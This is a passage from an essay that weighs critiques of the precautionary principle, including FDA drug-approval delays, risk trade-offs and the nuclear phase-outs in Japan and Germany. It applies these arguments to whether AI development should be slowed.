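So the paralysis argument succeeds against the strong principle as Sunstein defines it, but it doesn't show that caution does net harm. Sunstein contrasts his view with that of an earlier critic, Frank Cross, who thought that the principle had perverse effects. Sunstein's complaint is that the principle leads "in no direction at all", because it forbids going ahead with a technology just as firmly as it forbids regulating it. Showing that caution does net harm would require comparing the harm from going ahead with the harm from regulating, which the paralysis argument doesn't do.

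Many people feel guided by the strong principle, which is odd if it forbids everything. Sunstein argues that they feel this way because they apply it to only some of the risks they face. Psychologists have found that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they give more weight to an injury from a new drug than to a cure it would have brought. People also tend to look at one problem at a time and neglect a solution's effects elsewhere. Sunstein adds that they think of nature as benign, overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and react to a frightening outcome without asking how likely it is.

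These habits would explain why countries that all think of themselves as careful are careful about different things. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease. Sunstein thinks some selectivity is unavoidable, because no society can be highly precautionary about everything.

But the psychology doesn't show that people are too cautious overall. Sunstein himself lists biases that make people less cautious. Most people are unrealistically optimistic, workers in dangerous jobs persuade themselves that the jobs are safe, and officials neglect harms that will occur after they leave office.

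### Safety by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already made a different argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which Sunstein cites. He thought that people mostly don't know in advance what is safe and find out by trying things, and that the same activity often brings both danger and protection. In his example, a jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than at rest, but regular exercise lowers the risk over the whole week. A rule against anything that temporarily raises the risk would prohibit exercise that lowers it overall.

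Wildavsky opposed a policy he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until it is guaranteed to do no harm. Such a policy prevents some accidents, but it also keeps existing dangers in place because people never discover the safer alternatives. *Reject the Precautionary Principle a Threat to Technological Progress* (Conko, 2011) gives the example of airbags and antilock brakes, which make driving safer even though they have risks of their own.

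Unlike Sunstein's argument, which favours neither side, Wildavsky's favours allowing new technology. If people learn about safety by using a technology, blocking its use deprives them of that knowledge, and the loss grows with time. Thierer's case for permitting AI by default rests on the same idea, and neither argument applies to errors that nobody would survive to learn from.

A less drastic reply is that some trials risk less than others. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm argued that the precautionary principle would have forbidden the first experiment with genetically modified crops, because uncertainty was greatest before anyone had grown one, and so would have prevented all the evidence that later experiments produced. The philosopher Jonathan Hughes answered that a laboratory experiment puts much less at risk than a small field trial, which puts less at risk than commercial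 planting. A rule that applies only to serious harm can allow the first stage and make the next depend on the results. It can also require something short of a ban, such as a buffer zone between modified and ordinary fields.

Wildavsky's argument is weak against rules that require staged trials, because it is an objection to forbidding trials. But staging helps only if the small trials provide information about the large ones. Crops probably meet that condition better than AI does, if Amodei is right about how little researchers could learn from the weak models of 2023.

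### Trading one risk for another

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*, turned the complaint about side effects into a method. In their terms, the "target risk" is the danger a policy is meant to reduce, and a "countervailing risk" is any danger the policy creates. They then asked whether the two were the same kind of harm and whether they affected the same people. Most of the examples below are Sunstein's.

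| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset: workers stop handling asbestos and handle a substitute that also causes cancer | Risk transfer: a levee protects one town and floods the next |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution: cutting ground-level ozone spares people's lungs but may expose them to more skin cancer | Risk transformation: a ban on the insecticide DDT protects wildlife but leaves people in poor countries with more malaria |

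The left-hand column is easier, because the people who bear the new risk also get the protection. In the right-hand column, somebody has to decide how much each group's safety counts. Sunstein mentions European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some crops, which would prevent about one death a year in Europe at the expense of African farmers who could no longer export there.

Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to weigh both risks and look for measures that reduce both. They did not conclude that regulators should do less. Steel still suspects their method of bias. He complains that people who analyse risk trade-offs look only for the bad side effects of regulation, when a fair analysis would also count the good ones. For example, a policy that burns less coal to limit global warming also cleans the air. The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary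 Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that this is a criticism of the people who have used the method so far. He argues that analysts can use the same method to count good side effects as easily as bad ones. Manson seems right, but Steel's point is still a useful warning about any published list of precautions that backfired, since somebody chose which cases to include.

In 2004, the philosopher Max More proposed replacing the precautionary principle with a "proactionary principle". It starts from the freedom to innovate, which More considers vital to humanity. Under this principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology bears the burden of proof. They should count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, rely on science instead of popular fear, and choose measures in proportion to the size and probability of the danger.

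Apart from the burden of proof, More's approach is close to official precaution in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 also call for proportionate measures and for weighing the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. They give health priority over economic considerations, which More would presumably resist. Where the evidence is good, a regulator following More and one following the Commission would often reach the same decision. They would reach different ones where the evidence is poor, as it usually is for AI.

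### Attempts to repair the principle

Hughes thinks critics have mostly attacked a principle nobody holds. Harris and Holm claimed to be refuting a fairly weak version, but their version dropped the Rio text's condition that measures be cost-effective and required regulators to rule out even unlikely harms. They argued that, because people have choked on apple pie, the principle would have required its inventor to stop after making one. Hughes replies that advocates of precaution have in mind threats to many thousands of people, that people choose to eat pie, and that there is no evidence pie has increased the number of people who choke, since they might have choked on something else.

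Hughes concedes part of the criticism. Some advocates would never allow a practice without strong evidence that it is safe, and the Wingspread text can be read that way. Often there is no strong evidence that either allowing or prohibiting the practice is safe, and then the rule contradicts itself. The Wingspread participants also asked for a study of all the alternatives, including doing nothing, so their version overlooks less than its critics suggest. But it gives no guidance for cases where every alternative looks dangerous.

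Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, tried to find a version of the precautionary principle that is both demanding and coherent. He began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin never rules out every option, because there is always one whose worst outcome is at least as good as the others', but it is too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while the other is worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

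Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the feared outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. AI takeover arguably meets the first and third conditions, and the dispute over speculative harms is largely about the fourth. The second is a serious obstacle, because a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might add to the guaranteed minimum. A slowdown also doesn't guarantee a minimum, since it may only postpone the danger. Gardiner's principle could still support strict limits on AI for someone who thinks that no number of cures could make up for extinction.

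Steel objects that Gardiner has made the problem too easy. When a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires little sacrifice, almost every decision rule recommends it. Gardiner's conditions exclude the hard cases, in which precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail.

Steel's own solution lets people adjust the three parts of the tripod, within limits. He requires a precaution to be proportionate, which involves two tests. Under the consistency test, the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, people should prefer the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

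The arsenic figures show how consistency removes the paralysis. Suppose a rule forbids any policy that might plausibly cause at least 10 deaths a year. Keeping the old limit might cause 112, and the expense of the new one might cause 28, so the rule forbids both and fails Steel's test. With any threshold between 28 and 112 deaths, such as 50, the rule forbids only the old limit.

Maximin would give the same answer. When the death toll is the only thing that varies, a consistent threshold always picks the option with the less terrible worst case, so it can go wrong in the same way as maximin. If the new limit actually saves 5 lives a year and its expense causes 13 deaths, Steel's rule recommends a policy that kills 8 more people a year than it saves. The expected-cost test would do better here if someone could estimate the probabilities, but Steel doubts that regulators should wait for those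 estimates. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* therefore counts both Steel and Gardiner among those whose principle can overrule standard cost-benefit analysis.

The choice of threshold matters even more for AI. If the principle applies to any policy that might lead to thousands of deaths, it forbids developing advanced AI, because AI could take over, and it also forbids slowing down, because cures would be delayed. If it applies only to threats of extinction, delayed cures don't count against a slowdown. The principle then allows a slowdown unless slowing down creates its own plausible risk of extinction, perhaps by leaving the most powerful systems to less careful developers.

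Steel's book offers limited help with setting the threshold. He calls climate change a potential catastrophe but says a carbon tax would not be one, because it would lower world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. Manson finds both judgments plausible but says Steel neither defines "catastrophe" nor gives a way to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy.

The charge of self-defeat therefore holds against a rule that reacts to every plausible serious harm, whatever its size, but not against caution in general. It doesn't apply to the Rio text or to the expected-cost test, which already subtracts the harm that a precaution does. Advocates of caution do have to apply the same standard of evidence to the harms of delay as to the harms of AI, and so do enthusiasts for AI. Someone who takes AI takeover seriously because of theoretical arguments can't dismiss arguments about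 the harms of delay for being theoretical.

### When safety measures raise the stakes

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that a safety measure can do harm because it works, not just through the side effects discussed so far. They accept that AI threatens humanity's existence, and they present their argument as a puzzle whose conclusion they find disturbing.

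They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she will break her neck instead of a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has the same form:

1. AI will certainly have a safety failure, which the three define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
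2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not apply this conclusion to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

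Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny the first premise, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for several reasons. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. And if safety and danger stay evenly matched, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance.

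A second group would concentrate on limiting the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues think that the same difficulties apply, and that lost lives cannot be restored in any case. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea even if the climber then falls from a greater height, because the handles would help her get higher and also let her catch herself as she fell. Some AI safeguards may be like the handles. A reliable way to shut a system down, for instance, would make it easier to use and limit what it could do once it went wrong.

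The third group objects that the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village makes the first successful attack much bigger, but everyone should still save it. They answer that AI is less predictable than this example. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, and AI that seems safe might attract more money, which would bring the final disaster sooner.

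This last objection is more damaging than they allow, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without a safety measure AI soon causes a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and that a later one would kill a million. The measure would prevent the early disaster, and it has a probability *q* of preventing the later one too. Let *r* be the probability that the early disaster, if it happens, leads people to prevent the later one. The expected deaths are then

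- with the measure: (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000;
- without it: 10,000 + (1 − *r*) × 1,000,000.

Withholding the measure saves lives only if *r* is more than one percentage point higher than *q*, which means small disasters would have to prevent large ones more effectively than safety measures do. This condition is easy to miss in the climber's case because her first fall ends the climb. AI development could continue after its first disaster, and the next attempt would start with most of the knowledge and equipment from the last one.

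An early disaster might frighten people into stopping, and then *r* could be high. The attack by a swarm of AI agents that Amodei cites in his call for a slowdown killed nobody, yet it helped persuade him. But in that case stopping is what saves lives, and people could stop without waiting for 10,000 deaths. If they instead responded to the disaster with more safety measures of the kind that Cappelen and colleagues distrust, *r* would be low and the early deaths would have achieved very little.

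The argument is strongest against safety work that makes a dangerous system just reliable enough for its developers to keep scaling it up. This is a valid concern about some research, but it doesn't support developing AI faster. Cappelen and colleagues write that bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware are among the policies that might follow from their conclusion.

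## Deaths from delay: counting benefits that never arrived

The everyday form of the argument against caution is that patients die while a regulator takes years to approve a treatment that works. Researchers have studied deaths from delay most closely in medicine. In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and economists have argued for half a century about how much harm that rule does.

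The FDA can err by approving a bad drug or by delaying or rejecting a good one. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), argues that the agency suffers far more for approving a bad drug, because some of the victims are identifiable and newspapers report how they died. He says the people who die waiting for a good drug are in an "invisible graveyard". Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, also conclude that the FDA worries too much about harm from what it approves and too little about harm from what it doesn't, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

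Congress has given the FDA reason to delay approvals. In 1977 the political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quoted an FDA commissioner who could find no congressional hearing in the agency's history into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. But the FDA is also pressed to approve drugs. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that the drug industry pressed the agency a thousand times harder than consumer groups did. Patients may not know that a delayed drug would have saved them, but its manufacturer knows which sales it is losing and has a strong reason to object. These incentives make a bias towards delay plausible but don't show how large it is.

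Some critics of regulation estimate how many deaths result from delay. *Counterpoint*, an essay in Communications of the ACM against precautionary rules for AI, attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers. It also cites a model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 extra road deaths and a 25% delay to 112,400. Such figures depend on the share of deaths that the product would prevent. Trials can measure that share for a drug, but for driverless cars the essay relies on a forecast that they could prevent up to 90% of road deaths. If the true share is 45%, delay would cause half as many deaths.

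### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

A 1938 law required American drug companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could start selling it unless the agency objected within a fixed time. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she thought the testing was inadequate. In other countries, thousands of women who had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy gave birth to babies with missing or deformed limbs.

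Some American women took thalidomide too, because the law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, about 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to some 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reportedly pregnant. The doctors did not legally have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten of the women had deformed babies.

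European regulators missed the danger of thalidomide, while caution mostly kept the drug out of America. The case is unusually good evidence for caution because the countries that allowed the drug show what the American delay prevented. Kelsey also acted because evidence of safety was lacking, without proof of harm. If the drug's critics had been required to prove harm, the company could have sold it in America.

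Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the FDA's deadline and gave the agency control over trials on people. Applications became much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The case therefore supports checking safety before sale and supervising trials, but it provides little evidence on whether companies should also have to prove effectiveness.

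### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) asked whether the new law had helped the people it was meant to protect. He first estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) to the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Projecting this relationship forward, he estimated about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

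Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were all useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients would find out within about four years that a drug didn't work and stop buying it. But the new drugs of 1960–62 averaged 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after their introduction. He concluded that people had wasted very little on ineffective drugs, so the law could not have saved them much.

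Peltzman valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's worth to its buyers exceeds its price. He estimated the loss at $300–400 million a year, plus another $50 million from weaker price competition. Even on a pessimistic reading of medical experts' evaluations, the law prevented only $100–150 million of waste, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

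*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) begins its case that the FDA "kills and harms, on net" with this study. But Peltzman measured effects in dollars and analyzed safety separately. According to Seidman, he found in that separate analysis that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance. He still suspected that people would be better off accepting more disasters like thalidomide in exchange for faster progress, though Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative.

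The FDA objected that the decline had begun before 1962. The annual number of new drugs did fall from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, but Peltzman's model accounts for nearly all of that fall. The model is based on only 15 years of data, which is a better reason for doubt. The FDA also said the number of important new drugs had held steady, which would mean the law mainly stopped minor ones. Peltzman answered that the agency's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

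The weakest step is the assumption that doctors learn which drugs work. As Seidman points out, doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, and they depend heavily on what manufacturers tell them. So a drug may have sold steadily because it was good, or because nobody had found out it was useless.

One check comes from a later review of drugs that the FDA had approved only for safety, which the 1962 law required the agency to reassess. Outside experts evaluated more than 3,400 of them, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 effective for at least one use, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. It had not found the other third effective for any use.

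That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that waste was trivial, but it doesn't refute him. His main estimate covers new chemical entities, whereas most drugs introduced in those years were combinations or copies of existing ones. The review also counted products, not sales, and a drug without good evidence may still work. The review does show how slowly regulators remove a drug once it is on sale. The FDA issued its final decision on one group of hormone combinations in May 2026, and a drug may stay on sale while its case is open. Under a policy of permitting products first and correcting mistakes later, some corrections would probably take decades.

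### The drug lag

William Wardell, a professor of pharmacology, compared the individual drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He found that Americans waited longer for many drugs and never got others. This delay became known as the drug lag. Wardell reviewed the medical evidence and judged that most of the missing drugs should have been available. British doctors valued them, while many American doctors had never heard of them. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its greater caution, since the extra side effects in Britain seemed minor.

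At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, named practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs that suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who couldn't take the American alternative. But practolol damaged the eyes and abdominal linings of some British patients, a harm Americans avoided because of the lag in drug approvals, and its manufacturer withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

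The FDA at first denied that there was a lag. One official testified that Americans were not missing any important drug "known to be safe and effective", but Seidman notes that this was nearly circular, because the FDA considered a drug known to be safe and effective only when it had enough evidence to approve it. The agency later retracted the denial. Its staff told Seidman that a single official, who distrusted anything drug companies said, had been able to delay heart drugs, and that the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Managers then removed some of the bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell thought the agency had improved markedly.

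Some of the harm therefore came from applying the rule badly, and the FDA could reduce that harm without giving up the rule. Wardell wanted the FDA to release some drugs earlier and watch closely for side effects, rather than abolish approval.

Critics of the FDA also point to off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a condition the agency never assessed. If this works well, it is evidence against requiring proof of effectiveness for every use. But it can't show what would happen without safety checks, because these drugs have already passed them.

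The strongest recent evidence that speed saves lives comes from the pandemic. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Those vaccines still went through large randomised trials. Much of the gain came from faster testing and paperwork, which advocates of caution can support as readily as its critics.

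### A different threshold for each disease

An FDA lawyer told Seidman, "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today." The lawyer meant that the right amount of caution depends on what the patient stands to lose by waiting. The agency later approved thalidomide, under strict controls, for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer.

By convention, a drug that does nothing should have at most a 2.5% chance of being approved on the basis of a trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what that limit should be for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

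1. They set the harm of taking a useless drug with side effects at 0.07, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. The figure comes from national data on injuries caused by medical treatment.
2. They measured each disease's severity on the same scale, by adding its deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition was, and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.
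3. They assumed that a drug entering the trial had a 50% chance of working.
4. They looked for the threshold and the trial size that would together do the least expected harm, including harm to patients in the trial and to everyone waiting for its result.

Leaving out the harm done during the trial, the quantity to minimise is

½ × *N* × (0.07 × *α* + *s* × *β*),

where *N* is the number of patients, *s* is the severity of the disease, *α* is the chance of approving a useless drug and *β* is the chance of rejecting a good one. Loosening the threshold raises *α* and lowers *β*, which is a good trade when *s* is large.

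| Disease | Severity | US patients | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| **Lung cancer** | 0.45 | 290,000 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| **Alzheimer's disease** | 0.18 | 5.1 million | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| **HIV/AIDS** | 0.10 | 1.2 million | 2.8% | 2,087 |
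| **Diabetes** | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

The standard threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for five: diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Tabarrok takes the study as evidence that the FDA is "far too conservative" and regards the lenient errors as much smaller. They are much smaller in percentage points, but those five diseases account for about 74 million of the 97 million cases in the study. With the trial sizes in the table, the formula implies that using the standard 2.5% threshold instead of the best one does about three times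 as much expected harm for a diabetes drug as for a pancreatic cancer drug, because diabetes has about a thousand times as many patients.

A regulator who followed Montazerhodjat and Lo would accept weaker evidence for drugs against the deadliest diseases but would often ask for bigger trials for others, so the study does not recommend less testing overall. For 16 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is larger than the largest of the three conventional designs they use for comparison, which has 1,664 patients in each group.

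The thresholds depend on the assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best threshold would rise to 51.2%, and a lower chance would make it stricter. Tabarrok adds that the study assumes a fixed supply of drugs, although expensive trials discourage companies from developing them. That would make large trials more harmful than the study implies.

The FDA is also more flexible than a single 2.5% rule suggests. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the agency already accepts a greater risk of failure in drugs for patients with few other treatments. In 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a drug works. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) notes that the agency had allowed such methods for medical devices since 2010 but hesitated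 to allow them for drugs. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the first approach in the guidance still sets the standard by the conventional rate of false approvals, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a comment on a statistics blog, points out.

### Richer is safer

Caution might also lead to deaths among people who were never waiting for the product. Complying with a rule costs money, which leaves people with less to spend on things that keep them alive, such as medical care or a safer car. Critics of regulation call this argument "richer is safer".

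*The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) estimates that one person dies for about every $108.5 million of spending (range $83.1 million to $133.8 million). A rule that costs more than that per life saved would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

This effect is far weaker than in the older estimates Sunstein quoted, which implied that the expense of the stricter arsenic limit would cause 13 to 28 deaths a year. At Broughel and Viscusi's rate, it would cause two or three, even after adjusting for inflation. The lowest estimate of lives saved was five a year, so the income argument no longer counts decisively against the limit.

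The main doubt is how much low income itself shortens lives. Poorer people die younger, but illness also makes people poorer by keeping them from work, and a bad start in life can lead to both low income and poor health. A simple comparison of rich and poor people therefore exaggerates how many would die if a rule made people poorer. Broughel and Viscusi's method is less exposed to this problem because it concentrates on how people's own spending on health and safety changes with income, as a Mercatus Center summary explains. It still requires an assumption about how many deaths that spending prevents. Rules that prevent illness can also make people richer, since someone who avoids cancer keeps earning and has no hospital bill.

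If the estimate is right, a slowdown of AI that cost Americans $100 billion would cause about 920 deaths by making them poorer. That is a real harm, but the claim that delay would kill far more people depends on the cures they would miss.

### From preventable deaths to killing

Andreessen overstates his case when he calls deaths from slower AI "a form of murder". Murder normally involves an intention to kill, or at least extreme indifference to life, and a legislator who slows AI to prevent a catastrophe has neither. A more serious claim, which doesn't depend on the word "murder", is that the legislator harms the patients who die rather than merely failing to help them.

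Opponents of a pause sometimes defend this claim with the example of a surgeon. If a gunman prevents a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient, even though the disease was the immediate cause of death. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has harmed nobody, although people will die whom the cure could have saved. On this view, a government that forbids a treatment is like the gunman, because it uses force to stop somebody who was ready to help.

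Others reply that failing to benefit people harms them only if they were entitled to the benefit, whether or not anyone used force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation uses no force but still harms the patient, because the patient was entitled to have it finished. Someone who makes a scientist retire wrongs the scientist, but the patients whom the scientist's later work might have helped had no right to discoveries that had not yet been made. They can't sue for a cure that never existed, while they could sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer.

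The gunman comparison fits a ban on an existing drug that a patient wants and a doctor is willing to prescribe. It fits less well when companies never develop a drug because trials are too expensive, as with many of the drugs missing from Peltzman's count. Most of what a slowdown of advanced AI would delay is like the second case, since nobody has found the cures yet. But future patients would have a strong complaint against a government that banned all medical research, even though none of them had a right to any particular discovery, and the appeal to entitlement goes too far if it implies otherwise.

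The surgeon example also leaves out the reason for stopping the operation. If the surgeon's equipment might explode and kill everyone on the ward, stopping could be right even though the patient would die. With most drugs, the person who takes the risk also hopes to benefit, so a dying patient can reasonably ask for a treatment that the FDA hasn't finished testing. Thalidomide was different because the worst injuries were to children who had no say. An AI catastrophe would also harm people who never agreed to the risk, many of whom might have preferred to wait for the cures.

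The expected-cost test counts a death the same whether someone caused it or failed to prevent it. People who think causing a death is worse can adjust the test. The rule that saves 5,000 expected lives but causes 3,000 deaths through delay would then fail if each death from delay counted twice because the government caused it by force, since 6,000 is more than 5,000. But the adjustment also depends on who would cause the 5,000 deaths that the rule prevents. If a company would cause them by releasing a dangerous product, the government is protecting people from being killed, and those deaths have a claim to extra weight too.

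## The measured costs of caution and of ignored warnings

Showing that caution systematically does net harm would take evidence from many fields, not just medicine. Researchers would have to choose cautious decisions without regard to how they turned out, for example by drawing them at random from a complete list, and then estimate what would have happened under the most likely alternative to each. Economists have made such estimates for a few famous decisions about nuclear power and genetically modified rice. Defenders of caution point instead to warnings that governments ignored, and neither side chose its cases at random.

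### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The country's other reactors went out of service too, and within 14 months nuclear power's share of Japanese electricity fell from 30% to zero. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, followed the effects on people's health through four steps:

1. Power companies replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels.
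2. Electricity became more expensive.
3. People used less of it, including for heating.
4. More people died in very cold weather.

Electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power, so the three economists could separate the effect of prices from changes that affected the whole country. They estimated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have about 28% of its population. Popular accounts often misreport these details. Risk & Progress' *The Invisible Graveyard* puts all 1,280 deaths "in the following winter", and the website Human Progress gives the figure as if it covered the whole country.

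The most quoted conclusion is that ending nuclear production killed more people than the accident did. In a research brief, Neidell and colleagues wrote that no deaths had yet been directly attributed to radiation, that projections put the eventual number at 130, and that the evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people. Those last two figures total 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths estimated for the big cities. The conclusion therefore depends on extending the big-city estimate to the rest of Japan, which gives about 4,600 deaths if people elsewhere responded to prices in the same way. That may well be right, but the abstract of the revised paper leaves out the comparison with the accident.

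Even if the comparison is correct, it doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident. If a second accident would have killed as many people as the first, a shutdown that caused 4,600 deaths would have done net harm even if that accident had been certain. If a second accident would have killed 100,000 people, the shutdown saved lives on balance only if the chance of such an accident in those four years was above 4.6%.

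The evacuation deaths also don't clearly support either side. Human Progress counts them among the harms of the accident, but the evacuation was a precaution. Whether it did more harm than good depends on how many evacuees radiation would have injured if they had stayed.

Japan had more choices than running every reactor or none. It could have inspected the reactors and restarted them one by one, as it later began to do. It could also have kept them closed and helped poorer households with their heating bills, since the deaths that Neidell and colleagues counted came from high prices. However, their estimate left out air pollution from the extra fossil fuel, so it may understate the shutdown's harm.

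### Germany's phase-out

Pollution accounts for most of the harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out. Germany closed almost half of its reactors soon after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output, and they estimated how many deaths the extra pollution caused.

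Their working paper estimated 1,100 deaths and a total cost of about $12 billion a year. Deaths made up over 70% of that cost, which implies a value of nearly $8 million per death. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) spread those figures widely. In the 2022 published version, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

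A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and had two accidents of the worst kind, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.14% chance of such an accident each year. If the accident cost €1 trillion, closing all ten would avoid an expected loss of €1.4 billion a year, less than half the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost. Two accidents are a small number to base a rate on, but the true rate would have to be more than twice as high for the avoided loss to exceed that estimate.

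The result depends more on what Germany would otherwise have done. A 2002 law had already committed the country to phasing out nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. Compared with the 2002 timetable, the 2011 decision brought some closures forward but did not cause all of them. It may also have led Germany to build wind and solar plants sooner, in which case the true harm was smaller.

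With those reservations, Germany's nuclear phase-out is probably the best-documented case of a precaution that did net harm. Much of the harm came from closing reactors before coal plants. A government equally afraid of reactors could have closed the coal plants first, which would have exposed far fewer people to air pollution.

Both countries were giving up a technology they already had, so the two studies could use the reactors' past output to measure the loss. Human Progress also claims that decades of caution prevented engineers from developing much better reactors. This claim matters more to people who worry about new technology, and the loss it describes could be larger than any in the two studies, but it can't be measured the same way because reactors that were never built have no past output.

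### Golden Rice

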